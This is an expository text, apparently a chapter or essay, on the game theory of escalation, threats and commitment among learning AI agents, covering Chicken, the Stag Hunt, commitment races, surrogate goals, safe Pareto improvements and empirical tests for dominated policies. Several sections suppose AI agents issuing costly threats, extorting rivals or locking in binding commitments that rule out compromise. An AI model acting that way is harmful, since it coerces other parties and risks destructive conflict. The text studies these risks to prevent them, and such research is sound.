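In Chicken, escalating earns 2 − 13q more than holding back, where q is the share of the population that escalates, so its advantage shrinks as more members escalate. A population that starts with some of each type settles where 2/13 of its members, or about 15 per cent, escalate. Both sides then escalate in 4/169 of meetings, or 2.4 per cent, and only one side escalates in another 26 per cent.

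Escalation persists in this population even if everyone knows that 15 per cent of opponents escalate, because at that share escalating and yielding have the same expected payoff. If escalators became rarer, they would nearly always meet an opponent who yields, so their numbers would recover. In the brinkmanship version of the game, the same process settles at 77 per cent escalators.

This result assumes that all the agents belong to one population and can't tell which of them should yield. Suppose instead that one company's agents always meet another's, and that 16 per cent of the first group and 15 per cent of the second escalate. Escalating then gives the first group a slightly higher payoff than yielding, and the second group a slightly lower one. The gap between the two escalation rates widens until the first group always escalates and gets 5, while the second always yields and gets 1.

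Mutual escalation then disappears, but one side gives way permanently because of a one-point difference at the start. Mutual escalation may also be common while the agents are still learning. If both groups begin by escalating about half the time, both sides escalate in about a quarter of their first meetings.

*Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (Reddi and Vinnicombe, 2025) reports this kind of split between two agents trained with deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. The agents had to cross a 64 by 64 grid on intersecting paths. They received a reward for reaching the far side, a large penalty for colliding, and a small penalty for each step.

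Although the starting positions were symmetric, one agent learned to go straight and the other to step aside or wait. The agent that happened to find the reward first became the aggressive one. Reddi and Vinnicombe had expected the agents to share the burden of avoiding each other. Reddi and Vinnicombe don't say how many times they repeated the training, so the experiment shows that this split can happen but not how often.

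### Why learners settle on strict equilibria

The replicator results carry over to a large family of practical algorithms called "follow the regularized leader", which Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021) studied in *Survival of the strictest*. At each step, an agent using one of these algorithms, such as multiplicative weights, chooses the mixed strategy that maximizes its total payoff so far minus a penalty that keeps it from committing to one action too early. A Nash equilibrium is strict if every player would do worse by switching alone.

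They proved that, for these algorithms, strict equilibria are exactly the ones that are stable and attracting. Agents that start close enough to a strict equilibrium stay nearby and converge to it with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The result holds even if each agent sees only the payoff of the action it took, as long as the learning rate and the amount of random exploration shrink suitably over time. Convergence can't be certain, because an unlucky run of payoffs could push the agents away.

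Near a strict equilibrium, the equilibrium action earns clearly more than any alternative. If a rival in the Stag Hunt escalates 90 per cent of the time, escalating earns 4.4 more per round than holding back, a difference that soon outweighs random errors in the agent's estimates. At an equilibrium where players randomize between actions, those actions all have the same expected payoff, so nothing corrects a random change in how often a player chooses each one.

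In the Stag Hunt, mutual restraint and mutual escalation are both strict equilibria, so learning can settle on either. Two-player Chicken has two strict equilibria, in each of which one agent escalates and the other yields. The equilibrium in which each agent escalates with probability 2/13 is unstable for two separate learners, as it was for two populations. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only strict equilibrium is mutual escalation.

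The theorem doesn't guarantee that agents will settle at all. Matching Pennies has no strict equilibrium, and *Learning in Games with Continuous Action Sets and Unknown Payoff Functions* (Mertikopoulos and Zhou, 2016) notes that no-regret learners can cycle even in simple finite games. When a game has several strict equilibria, the theorem also doesn't determine which one agents will reach from a distant starting point.

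### Risk dominance and rare mistakes

Payoffs give some indication of which equilibrium is easier to reach. Mutual escalation is the risk-dominant equilibrium of the Stag Hunt because escalating is the better choice against a rival equally likely to take either action. A player loses 5 by unilaterally leaving mutual escalation, but only 1 by unilaterally leaving mutual restraint. Mutual restraint is payoff-dominant, meaning both players prefer it.

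Risk dominance matters for training because an untrained agent often chooses roughly at random. Two agents that each start by escalating half the time find that escalating earns 2 more per round, and they quickly learn to do it. Neither needs a hostile rival or a paranoid belief to learn this, because each is right about how the other is behaving at the time.

A population settled on one equilibrium may leave it if its members occasionally make mistakes. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) analyse what happens when such mistakes persist but become very rare. In Young's model, players choose a best reply to incomplete information about past play. As mistakes become rarer, the population typically spends almost all its time at one equilibrium, which Young calls stochastically stable. According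 to *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008), Young's theory predicts that in two-player, two-action games with two strict equilibria, the stochastically stable equilibrium is the risk-dominant one.

Suppose each of ten agents meets the other nine in every round of the Stag Hunt. Each responds to what the others did in the last round, but has a 1 per cent chance of doing the opposite by mistake. If all ten are at peace and two escalate by accident, each of the other eight sees two escalators among its nine rivals, or 22 per cent. That is above the threshold, so all eight escalate and the peace collapses. Once all ten are escalating, nine must hold back by accident in the same round to restore peace.

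With these numbers, an accident large enough to end the peace happens about once in 230 rounds, while one large enough to restore it happens about once in 100,000 trillion rounds.

However, the long run can be too long to matter. With a hundred agents, the peace ends only if 17 escalate by accident in the same round, which would take more than three quadrillion rounds on average to happen. A large population that starts at peace would in practice stay there, so its starting point is a better guide to its behavior than the theory of rare mistakes. The wait can be much shorter if agents also respond imperfectly to what they see, because a single mistake may then start a drift towards the other equilibrium.

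The prediction also depends on mistakes being about equally likely during peace and conflict. Suppose each of the ten agents makes a mistake with a small probability ε during conflict, but only ε⁵ during peace. The probability that mistakes end the peace is then on the order of ε¹⁰, while the probability that they end the conflict is on the order of ε⁹. As ε shrinks, the group spends almost all its time at peace. Preventing accidental attacks can therefore change which equilibrium lasts, even if the payoffs stay the same.

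### Beliefs that agents never test

The hopeful argument also assumes that experience makes beliefs accurate. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens. They may still be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. Since nobody does, the players never see evidence of the error.

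In one version of the Stag Hunt, Anna moves first. If she keeps her troops on alert, so does Ben, and each gets 1. If she withdraws, Ben can attack, which gives him 3 and her −4, or withdraw too, which gives each 4. Ben would in fact withdraw. But if Anna thinks he would attack with probability above 3/8, her best response is to stay on alert. She then sees Ben on alert every day, as she expected, and never learns that he would have accepted peace.

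Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call false beliefs about untried actions "superstitions". These beliefs can survive any number of rounds because untried actions produce no data.

Anna could withdraw once to find out whether Ben would attack. Suppose Ben either always attacks or never does, and she thinks the two are equally likely. The trial lowers her payoff by 1 on average in the first round, but if Ben is peaceful she gains 3 in every later round. The trial is worthwhile if each round has more than a 40 per cent chance of being followed by another. If she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Ben is an attacker, the chance of another round must be more than 93 per cent. These calculations assume that she survives an attack and can return to alert. Otherwise, a trial may never be worth the risk.

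Learning algorithms usually explore by trying actions at random, so simulated training can expose some superstitions. But exploration normally declines as training goes on, and a developer may forbid it where a mistake could start a real conflict. Exploration may also mislead an agent if its rival has seen too few conciliatory moves to have learned to respond well to them.

With three players, false beliefs can sustain outcomes that no Nash equilibrium allows. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) discusses a game in which two players leave the status quo alone because each fears a different one of the third player's two possible responses. Whichever response the third would make, one of the first two would gain by acting, but since neither acts, neither finds out.

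Levine and Fudenberg also gave conditions under which a self-confirming equilibrium must have the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample and corrected the theorem with a stricter condition.

Knowing the other side's payoffs can remove some of these errors without any experiment. If Anna knows that Ben prefers 4 to 3, she can work out that he would withdraw. Dekel and colleagues use this reasoning to narrow the set of self-confirming equilibria. They don't apply it to a player who has already done something unexpected, because the surprise may mean that the player's payoffs are not what others thought. An agent that reasons this way can therefore still misjudge a rival after the first unexpected move, when a crisis may already have begun.

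### What changes the outcome in training

Experiments on trained agents confirm that the starting point matters. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of simple agents on a Stag Hunt from an evenly spaced grid of 441 combinations of starting probabilities. With ordinary policy gradient, which adjusts each agent's probabilities to raise its own expected payoff, 27.0 per cent of the starts led to mutual cooperation. The algorithm and payoffs were the same throughout, so the starting probabilities accounted for the difference in outcomes.

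They then used Meta-MAPG, a method in which each agent also considers how its behaviour will affect what the other learns next. In a Stag Hunt, an agent that cooperates more makes cooperation more rewarding for its partner, which later benefits the agent itself. The share of starts that led to cooperation rose to 42.6 per cent, mostly because of pairs that started near the boundary between the two basins.

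The improvement came from anticipating the partner's learning. Over 100 paired runs, agents that anticipated only their own future learning cooperated in 27 per cent of cases, the same as with ordinary policy gradient, while those that anticipated only their partner's learning cooperated in 42 per cent. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, ordinary agents cooperated in 8 per cent of runs and Meta-MAPG agents in 37 per cent. Giving the correction more weight raised cooperation in the Stag Hunt to as much as 62.8 per cent.

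Those agents had only a few adjustable probabilities, and the benefit did not clearly carry over to neural networks. In a cooperative cooking game, the median score was zero for every method, and one exceptional run produced most of the apparent advantage of anticipating the partner. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, neural agents ended up defecting under every method. The experiments are good evidence that a training method can change which equilibrium simple agents reach, but they give little reason to expect the same from large models.

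The strategy that agents learn also depends on the mix of partners they meet. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated populations that combined ordinary learners with learners using LOLA, an earlier method that also anticipates how others will learn. In one version of the Stag Hunt, more than 86 per cent of the population had to use LOLA before everyone reached the cooperative equilibrium, while another version required no LOLA learners. A developer that trains its own agents this way may therefore achieve little if most of the agents they meet learn differently.

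Caution can make agents less cooperative. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) trained agents with different degrees of risk aversion on a Stag Hunt. An agent received 4 for hunting the stag if the other agent did too and 0 if it didn't, and always received 2 for hunting hare. The less risk-averse agents learned to hunt the stag and got a combined return of nearly 60. The most risk-averse settled on hare and got about 20. Neither action is risk-dominant in a single round with these payoffs, so the agents' attitude to risk could determine which one they learned.

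In the Stag Hunt between armed rivals, escalation is the cautious choice, because its payoff is never below 1, while holding back can yield −4. An agent that counts losses double would treat −4 as −8, so its threshold for attacking would fall from 1/6 to 1/10. Risk aversion makes a preemptive attack more likely in the Stag Hunt, although it may discourage an agent in Chicken from gambling that its rival will surrender.

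When their partners began to act partly at random, however, the risk-averse agents kept most of their return, while the agents that had learned to hunt the stag lost much of theirs. Cooperation between agents trained together may therefore break down when one of them meets a less reliable partner.

Some algorithms reach the better outcome consistently. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), three methods reached mutual stag hunting in all 30 runs, while the others did not converge consistently. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) simulated learners whose preferences followed prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. Most pairings settled on stag, but some settled on hare. In both experiments, stag was the better choice as long as the partner was at least 50 per cent likely to hunt it too. In the Stag Hunt between armed rivals, holding back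 is the better choice only when a side is more than 83 per cent confident that the other will also hold back.

Anticipating a rival's learning leads agents towards cooperation in the Stag Hunt, but in Chicken it should push each of them towards escalation. An agent in Chicken always does better if its rival yields, and it can teach the rival to yield by escalating more often, which makes yielding more attractive.

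## Why threats that are costly to carry out can still be worth issuing

Instead of escalating, an agent can threaten to escalate unless its rival yields. Carrying out the threat usually hurts both sides, so we might expect agents that avoid bad strategies never to do so, and their rivals never to believe the threat.

Suppose one agent, the threatener, demands 6 from another, the target. If the target refuses, the threatener can either do nothing or punish the target, which lowers the threatener's payoff by 2 and the target's by 8. Each cell lists the threatener's payoff first.

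| Threatener's plan | Target pays | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Punish a refusal** | 6, −6 | −2, −8 |
| **Drop the matter** | 6, −6 | 0, 0 |

Once the target has refused, the threatener gets −2 from punishing and 0 from dropping the matter, so punishing is strictly worse. But planning beforehand to punish a refusal is only weakly dominated, because the threatener gets the same payoff with or without this plan if the target pays. A threatener that is certain the target will pay has no reason to change its plan.

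The game therefore has two kinds of Nash equilibrium. In one, the target refuses and the threatener does not carry out the threat. In the other, the target pays because it thinks punishment is at least 75 per cent likely, and the threatener never has to punish it. Eliminating strictly dominated strategies removes neither kind of equilibrium.

### Threats that nobody should believe

Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter kind of equilibrium that excludes empty threats. A subgame is the part of a game that remains after a particular series of moves. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' plans form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those they never reach. After a refusal, the only decision left is the threatener's, and its best choice is not to carry out the threat. The target can predict this and refuse, so in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the target does not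 pay.

In 1978 Selten showed that this reasoning leads to an odd conclusion when a threatener has many targets. He imagined a chain store that faces a potential competitor in each of several towns. When a competitor enters, the store can either share the market or start a price war that costs them both money. Fighting the early entrants seems sensible because it could scare off the later ones.

In the threat example, suppose the threatener makes its demand to 20 targets in turn, and each sees what happened to those before it. Punishing the first refusal costs 2, which a single later payment would more than recover. But the last target knows the threatener would gain nothing by punishing it, since there are no later targets to deter, so it refuses. The 19th then knows that punishing it could not change what the 20th will do, so it refuses too, and the same argument applies back to the first.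 Selten called this a paradox because the logic is sound but deterrence still seems the more sensible policy.

### How a threat becomes credible

The threatener can solve its problem by giving up the freedom to back down. Schelling argued that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. If the threatener visibly commits, before the target decides, to punishing a refusal, the target loses 6 by paying and 8 by refusing, so it does better to pay.

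The commitment is still a gamble if the target might refuse anyway. If the target pays with probability p, a binding threat earns 6p − 2(1 − p) = 8p − 2 on average, while making no demand earns 0, so threatening is the best response whenever p is above 1/4. A binding threat is therefore not even weakly dominated, and can be worth issuing even when the target will probably refuse.

The threshold equals the cost of punishing divided by the sum of that cost and the demand. If automation cut the cost of punishing from 2 to 0.5, the threshold would fall from 25 per cent to about 8 per cent. The harm to the target matters to the threatener only because it makes payment more likely.

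A threatener that can't bind itself may be able to rely on its reputation. In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that the chain-store paradox can disappear if the competitors are slightly unsure about the store's motives. Suppose each of the 20 targets initially thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the threatener always punishes refusals, perhaps because it enjoys doing so. If an ordinary threatener didn't punish the first refusal, it would reveal that it was ordinary, and every later target would refuse. Punishing costs it 2 but keeps later targets unsure, so many of them will pay it 6 each. The first target can foresee that it would be punished for refusing, so it pays.

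In the model, with these numbers, the first ten targets pay without the threatener punishing anyone. A target certainly pays if the chance that the threatener always punishes is above (3/4)ⁿ, where n is the number of targets left, including itself. Near the end, the threatener has fewer future payments to protect, so targets start to refuse. With 100 targets, the first 90 would pay. Even if the initial chance that the threatener always punishes were only 1 per cent, the first 84 would pay.

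A third method is to leave the punishment to chance, as in Schelling's brinkmanship. Suppose a refusal sets off a crisis with a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that lowers the threatener's payoff by 20 and the target's by 80. The expected losses are again 2 and 8, but the threatener only has to let the crisis start and never has to choose to punish. This makes very destructive threats usable in minor disputes, where nobody would believe a threat to cause the disaster deliberately.

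### Why learning may not remove the plan to punish

Without any of these methods, an agent that learns from experience might still keep a plan to punish targets that refuse. The plan loses money only when a target refuses. If it works, targets stop refusing, and the agent no longer has the losses that could teach it to drop the plan.

Suppose 90 per cent of a population of threateners plan to punish, and 20 per cent of a population of targets refuse. A target that refuses loses 7.2 on average, while one that pays loses 6, so under replicator dynamics refusals become rarer. Threateners that plan to punish earn less than those that don't, but the difference shrinks as refusals become rarer. Once refusals have died out, about 85 per cent of threateners still plan to punish, which is more than enough to keep the targets paying. If more than about 31 per cent of targets had refused at the start,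 the plan to punish would have died out instead.

The domination-avoiding agents described earlier can still plan to carry out a threat if the target refuses to pay, because planning to drop it would do no better in rounds when the target pays.

However, these populations contain no mistakes or experiments. If a few targets kept refusing by accident, punishers would keep losing money, and the plan to punish might eventually disappear. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) tested this idea on the Ultimatum Game. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder that plans to refuse low offers is therefore making a threat that would cost it money to carry out. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the paper's version, the proposer offers 1 unit out of 40 and the responder accepts.

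Gale and colleagues simulated learning in large populations of proposers and responders, starting with every strategy equally common. To represent mistakes, they had a small fraction of each population learn a random strategy. When this fraction was the same in both populations, most proposers ended up offering 7 units. They offered 9 when the fraction was ten times as large among responders as among proposers, and 1 when it was a hundred times as large among proposers as among responders.

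Two weak forces compete. Responders who refuse occasional low offers do worse than those who accept them, which pushes responders towards accepting everything, while random mistakes keep some of them refusing. The first force weakens as low offers become rare. Whether the threat survives therefore depends on how often one population makes mistakes relative to the other, and it can survive even if mistakes are very rare in both.

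Gale and colleagues argue that responders should be noisier than proposers, because agents make more mistakes when less is at stake. When low offers are rare, a responder has little at stake in whether it would refuse one. They made noise depend on the stakes in this way and tried 16 versions from an even start. Proposers ended up offering 9 in all of them.

They also analysed a simpler game with only a high and a low offer, which has the same structure as Selten's chain-store game. In this game, the threat to refuse low offers survives if the responders are more than about 5.8 times as noisy as the proposers. If agents that make mistakes choose each option half the time, the same analysis of the threat example gives different results for different demands.

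| Demand | Targets pay if the chance of punishment is above | How noisy threateners must be, compared with targets |
|---|---|---|
| **6** | 75% | No amount is enough |
| **3** | 37.5% | About 8 times |
| **2** | 25% | About 1.9 times |
| **1** | 12.5% | About 0.7 times |

A demand of 6 fails because mistakes pull the share of threateners that punish towards one half, which is too low to make the targets give in. This demand could survive if threateners that made mistakes nearly always punished. Small demands are much more robust, and a demand of 1 can survive even if threateners and targets make mistakes equally often.

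These results depend on agents responding weakly to small differences in payoff. An agent that always switched to its best reply would drop the plan to punish as soon as refusals made that plan even slightly worse than not punishing. Gale and colleagues expect rare shocks to move the population to the subgame-perfect equilibrium eventually, but they think this takes too long to matter in experiments. Trained AI agents probably also face only weak pressure to drop such plans, because an agent whose opponents nearly always give in during training gets almost no feedback about what to do when one refuses.

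### Races to commit first

AI agents may be able to bind themselves more easily than people can. A developer could write a commitment into an agent's code, or an agent could delegate the decision to a successor built to carry out the threat. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents that care only about consequences will be bullies, who threaten others whenever the threat is likely to work, and cowards, who give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters more. Each agent therefore wants to commit first, much as a driver in Chicken could win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel.

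An agent can be influenced only by commitments it has learned about or predicted, so the first to commit in this race isn't necessarily the one that acts earlier in time. An agent may therefore want to commit before thinking carefully about the other side, because further thought might reveal a commitment it would have to yield to. Agents would all benefit from learning more before committing, but each has its own reason to hurry.

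The danger is that two agents each commit without knowing that the other has. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), gives an example in which two AIs can each build a successor that must demand 60 per cent of a disputed resource. If each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, both can lock in the demand before either finds out.

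Even agents that intend only to resist bullying could end up in this position. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share but use different definitions of fairness. Suppose they are dividing 10 units, and the second can use at most 5. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first gets about 6.7 and the second about 3.3. If each agent commits to the definition that favours it, their demands total about 11.7 and they fight, although neither thinks it is being greedy.

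Kokotajlo gives reasons why AI agents might make devastating threats even though people rarely do. People find it hard to bind themselves for life, while an AI might only have to alter its code. An AI might also be harder to retaliate against, and less worried about its reputation if it doesn't expect to meet many other powerful agents. These are reasons for concern, but they aren't evidence that agents will race to make such commitments. Kokotajlo describes the post's claims as weakly held and isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

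Commitment can also prevent conflict. A state that is growing stronger can't easily commit to not exploiting its future power, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now. A binding promise would remove that reason for war. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research programme for preventing conflict between very powerful AI systems, drawing on international relations, game theory and machine learning. The difficulty is making peaceful commitments easier without also making threats more credible.

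### Targets that commit never to pay

A target can also commit in advance to refusing. If the threatener knows that the target will never pay, it would only lose 2 by making a binding threat, so it does better not to make one. The target then keeps the 6 it would otherwise have paid.

This works only if the threatener learns of the commitment in time. Suppose the two sides decide simultaneously whether to commit.

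| | Target stays flexible | Target commits never to pay |
|---|---|---|
| **No threat** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Binding threat** | 6, −6 | −2, −8 |

If the threatener can't see the target's choice, committing never to pay is weakly dominated for the target, because it makes no difference when there is no threat and lowers the target's payoff by 2 when there is one. The commitment helps the target only by influencing the threatener. Each side therefore has a reason to make its own commitment visible early and to avoid seeing the other's, which starts a commitment race.

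If enough targets refuse to pay, they can deter threats against all targets, even when threateners can't tell who would refuse. For example, if 80 per cent never pay, a binding threat loses the threatener 0.4 on average. But a target that is threatened anyway would lose less by paying, so each target would rather let others do the refusing. Refusal also fails to deter a threatener that has already committed itself or is overconfident about being paid, and the target then suffers the full punishment.

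### Deflecting threats with surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a person gives an AI agent so that others will threaten something the person doesn't care about. This reduces the harm done by threats that fail. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

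*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is just as likely to work and costs her the same to carry out, but if the agent refuses, Bob's business is unharmed.

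In the threat example, suppose 30 per cent of targets refuse and the threatener punishes them all. A target loses 6.6 on average, 4.2 from payments and 2.4 from punishments. If the threatener directs every threat at a surrogate goal, the targets' average loss falls to 4.2, while the threatener still earns 3.6. A surrogate goal is less provocative than a policy of never paying because the threatener loses nothing by targeting it. The target also doesn't have to work out how likely a threat is.

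Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to threats to burn money in the same way as to normal threats. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with a normal threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. In early tests, some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to normal ones. The researchers therefore added instructions to make the models' responses more varied and to discourage the models from giving in to pointless threats.

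Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly, but a three-step method worked much better. The model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as the corresponding normal threat, and then responds to the rewritten version in a fresh context that doesn't mention surrogate goals. The fresh context matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless might be less willing to give in. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) matched the responses to normal threats slightly better but had more side effects. In situations without threats, it changed the models' chance of acting to stop money being burned by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 for the three-step method.

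The results show that a target's agent can be given a surrogate goal in simple cases. The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which newer models have since surpassed, and the models could only give in or refuse. The experiments did not test whether threateners would switch to the surrogate threat. Oesterheld and colleagues note that deciding how an agent should respond would be harder if the agent could also take countermeasures, such as running its own advertisements, or if the original threat affected a third party.

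### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, a concept Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced. A safe Pareto improvement changes a game so that every player does at least as well as in the original, however they would have played it. Such changes are useful when players can make binding agreements but disagree about what would happen without one. In Chicken, for example, each driver might expect the other to swerve and so refuse a deal that gives each an even chance of winning.

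*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) avoids this disagreement by keeping the strategic structure the same and improving the outcomes. In its version of Chicken, the second driver has a third option, Concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. Swerving strictly dominates conceding, so the second driver would never normally concede. Under their agreement, the drivers write their choices on paper and then act according to a rule.

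| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9 each | −2 each |
| **One dares, one swerves** | 5 for daring, 1 for swerving | 5 for daring, 3 for swerving |
| **Both swerve** | 3 each | 4 each |

If only the first driver writes "dare", the second concedes, and the first keeps 5 of the 8 units and gives the second 3. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. Every original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so each driver's best choice under any given belief stays the same. In both versions, a driver should dare only if the chance that the other will dare is below 1/6. The drivers can therefore accept the agreement without settling who would have won.

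The argument assumes that players never use strictly dominated actions and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Either assumption may fail for AI agents. Some no-regret algorithms can keep playing strictly dominated actions, and an agent that reacts to how a situation is described might dare more often once it knows that a crash is less likely.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments between players made safe Pareto improvements more common and more valuable in randomly generated games. If players can also make contracts with an outside party, such as an insurer, improvements exist in essentially every game where the players' payoffs don't always add up to the same total. Finding them may still be difficult. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) showed that in some settings even deciding whether one exists is computationally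 hard.

Agents that can read each other's programs could also "renegotiate", as described in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). Their programs first work out what their original strategies would have done. If the result would be wasteful for both, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for each.

### Obstacles to surrogate goals

A surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) acknowledges that the target may still hand over resources, which could make a malicious agent more powerful. The method prevents only the harm that results when an agent carries out its threat. This is still valuable if that harm is far worse than losing the resources, but it achieves little if targets nearly always give in.

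The threatener must also believe that the agent cares about the surrogate goal. Even then, if the agent treats both threats alike, the threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. That would encourage threateners to switch to the harmless threat, but a threatener that didn't understand the arrangement might then carry out the original threat more often.

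Center on Long-Term Risk's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that the threatener may be the only one who knows how much each threat would cost it to carry out. Suppose the target assumes that the original punishment costs the threatener 2, and chooses a surrogate that costs the same. If the original really costs only 1, the threatener will prefer it to the surrogate. A surrogate that costs 1 would avoid this, but if the original does cost 2, the surrogate would lower the chance of payment needed to make a threat worthwhile from 25 to 14 per cent, so the target might receive more threats.

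Players may also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to adopt, since each can divide the gains differently. DiGiovanni warns that AIs, or the people overseeing them, might lock in commitments that rule out such improvements, or weaken other parties' incentives to accept them. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) outlines tests intended to find models that would behave this way.

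## Testing whether trained agents' strategies are dominated

Unlike the games so far, a trained agent doesn't come with a payoff table, and nobody can tell from its parameters how it would do against every possible rival. To find out whether its strategy is dominated, a tester has to build the table by running agents against each other.

This method is called empirical game-theoretic analysis. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) traces it to simulations of bidding and pricing agents from around 2000. One early study helped explain why a 2003 tournament between supply-chain agents was prone to ruinous price cutting.

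A test for dominance has five steps:

1. Choose some trained policies for each side. A policy is an agent's complete rule for choosing actions, so it counts as one strategy even if a game lasts thousands of moves.
2. Run every policy on one side against every policy on the other, many times.
3. Average the payoffs for each pairing.
4. Enter the averages in a table, which is the empirical game.
5. For each policy, search for a mixture of the other policies that does better in every column.

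*Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) defines strategies more broadly, as distinct styles of play that researchers identify by watching the game. In either case, the tester chooses the matchups, so the table can include opponents that an agent learning from its own history would rarely meet.

### Searching for a dominating mixture

Suppose a state has three trained policies for dealing with a neighbour. Open trades freely and keeps few defences, Fortify spends on defences instead of trading, and Escalate strikes first in any dispute. Simulations against a peaceful neighbour and a hostile one give these average payoffs:

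| | Peaceful | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | 8 | −6 |
| **Fortify** | 0 | 0 |
| **Escalate** | 2 | −5 |

No single policy dominates Escalate, because Open does worse than Escalate against the hostile neighbour and Fortify does worse against the peaceful one. To check mixtures, let u(k, j) be the average payoff of policy k against opponent j. The linear program gives each policy other than Escalate a weight w(k) and looks for the largest possible margin v:

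- maximise v
- subject to Σ w(k) u(k, j) − u(Escalate, j) ≥ v for every opponent j
- with no weight below 0 and all the weights adding up to 1.

A mixture's margin is the smallest amount by which it beats Escalate in any column. Escalate is strictly dominated exactly when the largest margin of any mixture is above zero.

With only two alternatives, we can solve the program by hand. If the mixture plays Open with probability w and Fortify otherwise, it beats Escalate by 8w − 2 against the peaceful neighbour and by 5 − 6w against the hostile one. The first amount rises with w and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at w = 1/2, which gives a margin of 2. This even mixture earns 4 against the peaceful neighbour and −3 against the hostile one, while Escalate earns 2 and −5.

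Solving the program also produces a belief, for the same reason that Pearce's lemma holds. In this example, the belief is a 3/7 chance that the neighbour is peaceful. Under that belief, Open and Fortify each earn 2 more than Escalate, and under any other belief at least one of them beats Escalate by more than 2. When a policy is not dominated, the program produces a belief that makes the policy a best response. The tester can then ask whether a real agent is likely to hold that belief, which the lemma does not address.

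### How many runs are enough

The averages in the table are estimates. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far they are likely to be from the true values. If payoffs lie in a range of width R, the chance that the average of n independent runs is off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²/R²).

Suppose payoffs lie between −10 and 10, so R is 20, and each side has five policies, which gives 25 cells. The tester wants to be 95 per cent confident that every average is within 0.5 of its true value. Dividing the allowed 5 per cent chance of error equally among the cells leaves 0.2 per cent for each. The bound becomes 2 exp(−n/800) ≤ 0.002, so n must be at least 800 × ln 1,000, or about 5,500 runs per cell. The whole table takes about 138,000 runs.

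Halving the permitted error would quadruple these numbers. Estimating the other side's payoffs as well doubles the number of averages to 50 but raises the requirement only to about 6,100 runs per cell. The tester can then carry out several rounds of elimination without further runs, because the guarantee covers all the averages at once.

An error of 0.5 in each cell means that the margin can be wrong by up to 1, because the mixture may look 0.5 too good while the policy looks 0.5 too bad. The tester should therefore report one of three results:

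| Estimated margin | Result |
|---|---|
| **Above 1** | Dominated |
| **From −1 to 1** | Undecided |
| **Below −1** | Undominated |

Escalate's margin of 2 makes it dominated by this standard. If it had earned 5 against the peaceful neighbour instead of 2, the margin would have been about 0.7 and the result would have been undecided. These limits hold for every possible mixture, so they still apply even though the program tends to pick mixtures whose results were high by chance.

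Hoeffding's inequality allows for payoffs that vary as much as their range permits. If the payoffs' standard deviation is 3, a normal approximation gives about 340 runs per cell for the same precision.

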